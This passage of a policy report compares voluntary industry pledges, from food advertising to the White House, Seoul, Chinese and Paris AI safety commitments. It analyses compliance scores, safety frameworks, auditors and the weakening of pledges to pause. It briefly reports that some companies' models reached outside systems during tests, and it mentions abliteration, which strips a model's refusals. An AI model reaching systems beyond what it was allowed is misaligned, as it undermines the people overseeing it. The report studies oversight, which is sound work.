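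A growing share of the remaining television advertising comes from companies outside the initiative. In 2022, 6- to 11-year-olds saw 1,046 food commercials, including 332 from fast-food chains outside the initiative and 63 from the two member chains, McDonald's and Burger King.

The two sides also measure different things online. Two-thirds of the children in one study saw branded content for sweets, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube, according to FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026). Range and Fentonmiller cite research that found no food advertisements on YouTube Kids or on videos made for children. Both findings can be true if the brands appear in the videos themselves, such as when a child influencer eats a particular snack, whether or not the snack's maker is paying.

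In January 2026 members revised the pledge to name streaming platforms, podcasts and gaming platforms. BBB National Programs' *Companies Agree to Revisions to Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative* (2026) acknowledges that the pledge already covered members' advertising in such media. The revision therefore mainly clarified an existing promise, although FoodNavigator described it as an expansion.

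### Rules that bind every advertiser

A law can bind companies such as Chuck E. Cheese and Topps without their consent, and the government writes the definitions. Chile's law restricts the marketing of foods high in sugar, salt or fat and requires warning labels on them. The Obesity Evidence Hub, an Australian information service, credits the law with significantly reducing how much of these foods people bought and ate. Shoppers also saw the labels, so it is hard to tell how much the marketing restrictions contributed.

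London provides a test of advertising restrictions without new labels. Its transport authority stopped accepting advertisements for unhealthy food across its network, and household purchases of such food fell measurably, according to the same service. The authority controls the advertising space, so it could refuse any company's advertisement, just as the comics wholesalers could refuse any publisher's comics.

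Comparisons between countries are less encouraging for both laws and pledges. *Global benchmarking of children's exposure to television advertising of unhealthy foods* (Kelly, Vandevijvere and colleagues, 2019) covered 22 countries and found no sign that those with existing laws or pledges had healthier food advertising than those with neither. According to the Global Food Research Program (2020), channels in countries where the industry regulated itself showed 3.8 advertisements for unhealthy food an hour at children's peak viewing times, compared with 2.6 in countries with no policy. This difference does not show that pledges increase advertising, because companies have more reason to write a pledge in countries where they advertise heavily and fear legislation.

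Powell and colleagues recommended restricting advertising by time of day instead of by the share of children in the audience. Since January 2026, the United Kingdom has banned television commercials for less healthy food before 9 pm and paid online advertising for it at any hour. The television ban applies during family talent shows as well as cartoons. However, businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and companies can still advertise a brand without showing a restricted product.

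## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

The promises that the White House obtained from AI developers in 2023 set no limits that an outsider could measure, unlike food companies' promises on things such as grams of sugar per serving. Nobody had the job of checking whether the developers kept them. In September 2026, six companies signed a shorter set of promises with President Trump and agreed to bring in outside auditors. In December they set a date for hiring the auditors.

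### Eight commitments, three rounds of signatures

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after announcing its Apple Intelligence product. The companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, known as red-teaming, with attention to weapons, hacking and harm to society;
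2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose;
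7. research the risks AI poses to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers, students and citizens understand and benefit from the technology.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of existing models. A company could therefore have released an untested model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without breaking its commitments. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one, which made more sense for firms behind the frontier. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

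### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, for instance, they checked whether the company offered a bounty and whether the bounty covered AI systems. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's leading one.

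| Company | Signed | In the Frontier Model Forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
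| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3%. The first round of signatories averaged 69.0% and the second 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else.

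Different versions of the study give the overall average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The individual scores average 53.3%, but only if Adobe scored 50.0% and not the 36.7% given in the conference paper. If Adobe did score 36.7%, the averages given for the second round and for companies outside the Forum would also be wrong.

The conference paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The correct figure is 17%. An average of 22.9% is impossible because eleven companies scored zero on the three questions and the other five scored at most two points each, for a maximum of 10 out of 48 points, or 20.8%.

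Companies did best on the commitments that required the least of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note they have a market incentive to do anyway. All 16 also got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two did red-teaming that covered every risk on the list. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

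### Did the most willing firms sign first?

The most willing firms in the table seem to have signed first and then done the most. This is roughly the pattern to expect if careful firms sign readily and risky ones hold back, but several other explanations need to be ruled out before drawing that conclusion.

Time since signing explains little of the gap between the first two rounds, because the first-round companies signed about 17 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence and the second-round companies about 15 months before. Apple signed only five months before, so its 13.3% may partly reflect the shorter time.

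Early signing is hard to separate from Forum membership in this sample, because six of the seven first-round companies were Forum members and no later signatory was. The exception is Inflection, which signed in the first round but scored below the second round's average. Without it, the first round's average rises to 74.4%, which is the Forum members' average. Inflection's score is some evidence that early signing alone does not go with a high score, but one company is weak evidence, especially since Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

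Forum membership also counted directly towards the scores, since it was the main evidence for one of the indicators on sharing information about risks. But one indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this can explain only a little of the gap between members and non-members, which was about 34 points.

Company size doesn't explain the scores well either. Large companies can afford more people to work on safety and document that work, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all did fairly well. But Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last, and IBM scored far below Anthropic, which had a small fraction as many employees.

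Some commitments did not suit the companies that made them. Protecting model weights means little to a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produced sound or images, but received full scores for labeling such content because they had nothing to label. Without these two commitments, the first round's average falls to 67.7% and the second's to 41.3%. The gap grows slightly, from 24 percentage points to 26, because the full scores for content labeling had raised the later signatories' average. A poor fit with other commitments, such as red-teaming, could still account for part of the gap.

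The hardest problem is that the scores measure only what companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to publish any. A developer may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Bounties for reporting flaws are a better test, because a company has to publicize a bounty to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 34.4%, so at least some of the low scores probably reflect a failure to act.

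The order of signing may reflect the White House's choices more than the companies' willingness. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI risks. Those four companies founded the Forum and signed the commitments in July, and later got the four highest scores. If officials began with the leading developers and wrote the commitments with them in mind, those developers would sign first and score best, however willing other companies were. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better.

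That counts against a large added effect, which is measured against what the signatories would have done anyway. The researchers' automated search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, so companies could get points for work they had done before signing. The EPA's 33/50 programme had the same defect because it let factories count earlier cuts in pollution. Scoring each company when it signed and again at the end of 2024 would have been more informative, though any improvement might still have had other causes, such as customers demanding safety documents.

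The study also cannot measure reach, because it scored only signatories. It left out xAI, which Elon Musk launched in the month of the first signatures, and the image generator Midjourney. A company may be missing from the list because it refused, was not invited, or did not yet have a product, so the gradient among signatories does not show that other firms would have scored lower still. Even a perfect set of scores for the signatories would not show what share of the hazard lay outside the group.

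### The trouble with vague promises

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is less agreement than it sounds, since two people answering yes at random about half the time would agree on 50%. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments and companies' uneven documentation as main causes of the disagreements.

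For example, the companies committed "generally" to several aims, including protecting children. That could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Meta got the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers' scores are generous in this respect, because they gave credit for any reasonable step towards an aim and deducted nothing for conduct that worked against it.

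A vague promise also lets a company judge for itself whether it has kept it. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its bounty programme without specifying that the bounties covered AI. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each commitment, although this is still the company's own account.

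MIT Technology Review had run into similar limits a year earlier, when it asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments. All but Inflection replied. The replies contained more evidence of red-teaming, content labels and safety research than of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report problems.

The study recommended that future commitments specify what would count as success, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public check the results. It also proposed that companies report after six months on what they had changed because of their commitments. Such reports would at least have forced each company to publicly estimate its own *b*, the share of harm it would have prevented anyway.

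### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. Of the six companies, only xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

The main text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

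- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
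- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but it created no new legal duty.

By the standards of the 2023 study's advice, the Accord is better targeted, because it addresses companies that build frontier models rather than software firms that mostly use them. It is hardly more precise. It calls for "robust internal controls" without defining "robust", and critics objected to its vague language, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The public may also be less able to check on companies than before. The 2023 companies promised to publish reports on their models' risks, whereas the Accord's auditors report to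 the board, and none of its four layers involves publishing their findings.

There is no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The broadcasters, comics publishers and games companies had all acted while lawmakers or regulators were threatening to step in, but on the day of the signing Trump promised not to support guardrails or other restrictions on AI. The AI companies therefore had little reason to fear that a weak performance would lead to a strict federal law, at least under this president. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

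Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Including those measures in the Accord has almost no added effect unless it stops a company from dropping them later. The outside auditors and board committees could change more.

### A pledge drafted by a signatory

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He had discussed it with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests before Trump's lunch for technology executives. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

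A company that drafts its own obligations is unlikely to include any it would find hard to meet. But companies may break even terms that suit them, as British games companies did with loot box principles they had helped to design.

Three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the Accord as Washington's answer to these safety failures. The disclosures show that the Accord includes developers whose models can do damage. They are poor evidence that its members are less careful than other developers, because the companies with the strongest models are also the most likely to run such tests, and a company that discloses an incident may be more careful than one that stays silent. The disclosures therefore do not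 establish that the Accord resembles the chemical industry's programme, where heavy polluters joined because they needed the protection of a good name.

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the Accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six agreed to do:

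| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

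These promises are the easiest to check in either set of White House commitments, because by February anyone will be able to ask whether a company has an auditor. They are also easy to keep, because a company can form a team and hire an auditor without making any model safer, and it has promised only to aim for the board meeting. As Stan observed, the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

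The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. The food companies each began with their own nutritional limits and took about seven years to move to common ones. The regular meetings between AI companies could produce a shared standard sooner.

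The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors. TRUSTe, which sold privacy certificates under the same arrangement, skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews. An auditor with a reputation to protect may do much better, but if the findings stay with the board, outsiders will find it hard to tell. A few American states have begun to require audits or safety reports by law, which gives some of these companies another reason to hire auditors and will make the Accord's own effect harder to isolate.

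The president's signature also does not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust suits like the one chatbot subscribers had filed 11 days earlier. The Accord commits competitors to regular meetings, so they may have a legal reason to keep their shared standards modest.

### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, according to Stan. Their companies therefore had at least a chance to learn of it. It is unclear whether they declined to sign or were never asked. Apple, IBM and seven other signatories of the 2023 commitments did not sign the Accord either, and there is no public evidence that they were asked.

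The two absent companies, Microsoft and Amazon, scored 73.3% and 66.7% in the 2023 study, well above Nvidia, which signed. xAI had no score. These results do not fit the idea that careful firms sign and careless ones stay out. A company's willingness to sign also seems to change over time, since Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign in 2023.

Despite these gaps, the Accord's reach is probably high for dangers that only the strongest models pose, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed. Its reach is much lower for harms that weaker models can cause, because none of the six signatories is a small developer or based outside the United States.

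Microsoft and Amazon also matter because, with Google, they run the three largest cloud services, on which many smaller developers depend. If they had signed and agreed to require similar checks from their customers, the Accord could have reached developers who would never be invited to the White House. But the four layers apply only to a company's own models, so even Google has made no promise about the developers who rent its computers.

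## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Paris Call of 2026

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were more international than the Accord's. The original 16 included Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

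### What the companies promised at Seoul

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates the eight White House commitments of 2023 as current best practice and then goes further. Each signatory promised to:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025;
- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and check whether its models had reached them;
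- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), illustrates how thresholds are supposed to work. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could give someone with basic scientific training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tests for this ability and does not release a model that has it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

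The promise to hold back a model is the commitment most likely to cost a company money, but each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments also cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. A developer a few months behind the frontier could therefore argue that the commitments don't apply to its current model, much as it could under the July 2023 text.

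### Who published a framework

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the results in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the 20 signatories stood as follows:

| Published | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
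| Neither | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so on this point the commitments could add little. The other companies are better evidence of the commitments' effect. METR's August 2024 study covered only those three frameworks, but METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, just after the deadline. Without the deadline, that many companies would probably not have published such similar documents within months of each other. But the count was still 12 in December, so missing the deadline seems to have had little consequence for the signatories that had not published a framework.

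At least two signatories were still late in mid-2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

Of the six organisations that published neither kind of document, all but Inflection release open-weight models. A framework matters more for open-weight developers in one respect, because they have to get the decision right before release. Meta had published a framework while releasing open-weight models, so releasing them does not prevent a developer from writing one.

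Not all of the 12 frameworks contain what the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. By this stricter count, 30% of the signatories had done what they promised, compared with 60% if having any framework is enough.

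Even these counts are a poor measure of quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same 12 companies and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to determine later whether it had kept its word. A company could have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%, by adopting every leading practice found among its peers.

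A developer without a published framework may still take precautions. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, required organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of security work, and kept that restriction in place. Z.ai's delay resembles what the Seoul signatories promised, but the company had published no threshold, so outsiders could not tell what test result, if any, would have stopped the release.

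### China's own commitments

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, but they did sign a domestic set that China's AI industry alliance launched in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories, which also include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and all three Chinese firms on the Seoul list. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the 17.

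*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that the two texts have a lot in common. Both sets of companies promised to try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release, to be open about what the models can do, and to put people in charge of safety. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and, unlike the Seoul text, has a line on open-source releases. But it contains no promise to publish a framework or to hold back a dangerous model. Companies are to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not oblige them to stop when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines might have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it embraced AI.

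The organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and Singer writes that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. DeepSeek's absence from the list should therefore not be read as a careless firm's refusal. A Chinese firm may gain more from a promise its own government supports. The think tank that announced the domestic commitments belongs to China's industry ministry, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A firm that signs the domestic commitments may expect them to become law, as American broadcasters' limits on advertising eventually did.

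There is less evidence on whether the companies have kept these promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic commitments. The claim about DeepSeek is disputed, because that round may have been only the alliance's plan for future work, with nothing yet for companies to sign. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the alliance has led separate commitments on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed.

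### Signatories and outsiders in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, the only comparison in this report that includes both signatories and non-signatories of the Seoul commitments. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The highest possible score was 4.3.

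| Company | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Answered the Index's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
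| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67, which is what we would expect if careful firms sign and risky ones stay out. But the top three companies account for most of the gap. The other four signatories average 0.80, not much better than the non-signatories. Chance could also produce a gap this large, since six of the 36 possible pairs of companies, or one in six, average 0.67 or less.

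A published framework seems to be a better sign of a careful developer than a signature on a promise to publish one. The five companies with a framework have an average score of 1.78, and the four without one have an average of 0.64. Only three of the 126 possible groups of four have an average that low. But a framework is not a reliable sign, since xAI had one and scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which had none. The Index found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

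Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and came last in the Index. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers, that businesses using open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the document it promised, though it may be a fair defence of how the company releases its models.

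Using the Index for this comparison is partly circular, because one of its 37 indicators is signing at Seoul and four more measure the quality of safety frameworks. A rough correction is to average the published letter grades for only the four categories that contain none of these indicators. On that average, signatories score about 1.06 and non-signatories 0.39, while companies with a framework score 1.40 and those without score 0.30. The gaps are nearly as wide as before, so double counting explains little of them.

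The signatories are only slightly ahead, however, in the Current Harms category, where they average 1.3 and the non-signatories 1.2. This category covers safety benchmarks, privacy, major incidents and military use, among other things. It has more to do with how products behave than the other categories, which mostly reward testing programmes, policies and disclosure. The Seoul signatories may therefore be ahead mainly in their procedures and disclosure, although nine companies are too few to be confident about a single category.

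Openness affects the scores in another way. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. A developer that does careful work but tells nobody about it would score badly, as it would in the study of the White House commitments.

Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers would bias the comparison if they were stricter with some companies than with others, and they might be harder on one whose leaders play down the gravest risks, as the Index accuses Mistral's leaders of doing.

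The table also lacks a company that has promised nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed the Chinese commitments, so the Index compares companies that made one promise with companies that made a somewhat weaker one. The study of children's apps lacked such a comparison group too, since every app's developer had at least promised Google to follow the privacy law.

### How rivals weaken a promise to pause

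The four companies with the highest scores, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some did so by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before any government had asked for one. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, and the Index traces the retreat to version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

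OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework recommends its measures to the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers take them. The company says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

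In December 2025, METR still quoted Meta as promising to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. If the Index is right, Meta weakened that promise within the next six months.

The argument about rivals is a serious one, but it holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a careful developer prevents 70% of the harm its models could do and its rivals prevent 30% of theirs. If it pauses completely, the remaining 30% of its hazard disappears. If a share *s* of its customers moves to the rivals and creates the same potential for harm there, the rivals let through 70% of that. The pause does more harm than good only if

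0.7 × *s* > 0.3

which means that more than about 43% of the customers would have to move. If the rivals were just as careful, the pause would do no net harm even if every customer left. The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out the research and influence that Anthropic feared losing. But it shows that "others will carry on" is not enough by itself. A company also has to argue that many of its users would go elsewhere and that they would be much less safe there.

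Those rivals include fellow signatories as well as outsiders such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead. If each had trusted the others to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to add a condition about competitors. A signatory's non-compliance, or just the fear of it, can therefore weaken a commitment in the same way as another firm's refusal to sign.

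The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons. A company that raises its thresholds or adds an exception in a published update could argue that it is still complying, even though its policy is weaker. METR's archive of old versions at least makes the changes easy to trace.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the Index's reviewers, described the retreat more harshly. He said companies had backed away from releasing systems only with suitable safety measures and were now planning to release them even when that was demonstrably unsafe.

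In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Index points out that all these offers depend on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

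Under such conditions, one large holdout would release all the other developers from their commitments. The reach formula counts only the harm that an absent developer's own models could do, so it understates the harm of its absence if that absence also gives the signatories a reason to do less. The Responsible Care programme may have prompted chemical companies outside it to pollute less, but among AI developers, outsiders seem to influence the signatories instead, at least on pausing.

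### What latecomers copied

Some practices did spread. xAI had only a draft framework in March 2025 but replaced it with a finished one by December. Nvidia joined the Seoul list in February 2025 and had a framework by March. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous Index to fourth, partly because it described more fully how it identifies risks and how they might lead to harm.

Of the eight companies that the previous edition also graded, however, only Meta improved its overall grade. Three kept the same grade and four received lower ones, including OpenAI and xAI. Two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, may have contributed to the lower grades. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders' good practices are steadily improving other companies' practices.

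The Index links the later, fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, so they should not all be credited to the Seoul commitments or to imitation. The Seoul commitments are more likely to have caused the burst of publication around February 2025.

The practice of publishing a framework seems to have spread most easily, since it requires little of developers and anyone can check it. Willingness to give up a product spread much less. METR found conditions for halting development but not deployment in Nvidia's framework, and the reverse in xAI's.

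### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced another set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the earlier efforts it builds on. The full text appears in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers of frontier models promised to:

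- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use;
- work towards clear internal responsibility for safety, with independent oversight.

Governments, researchers and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

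The shutdown promise is new compared with Seoul, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. But the phrase "within their control" excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration (altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but they make no specific promise to prevent this.

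*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no common risk limits and gives the companies no deadlines. The Seoul commitments had no common limits either, but they required each company to set its own, and they included a deadline. Since that deadline seems to have prompted most of the frameworks, leaving one out of the Paris Call looks like a step backwards. The promise of outside testing is also weak, because the text asks only for testing "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that thinks its present arrangements are adequate can comply without changing anything.

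Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments, but leaves out Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatures.

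Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

As at Seoul, whether a company signed in Paris is a poor guide to how careful it is. The Paris signatories include the two highest-scoring companies in the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the lowest, Mistral. Google DeepMind, in third place, did not sign. Neither did Meta, but both Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were not refusing voluntary commitments in general. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

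Whether a company signs may depend more on who is asking than on how careful the company is. All six companies in the White House Accord are American, all 17 in the first round of Beijing's commitments are Chinese, and six of the ten in the Paris Call are based in Europe, Canada or Japan, if we count Hugging Face as American. A company may sign to please a government that regulates it, buys from it or can hold back its rivals. If so, the commitments a developer has signed are better evidence of its political ties than of its risks.

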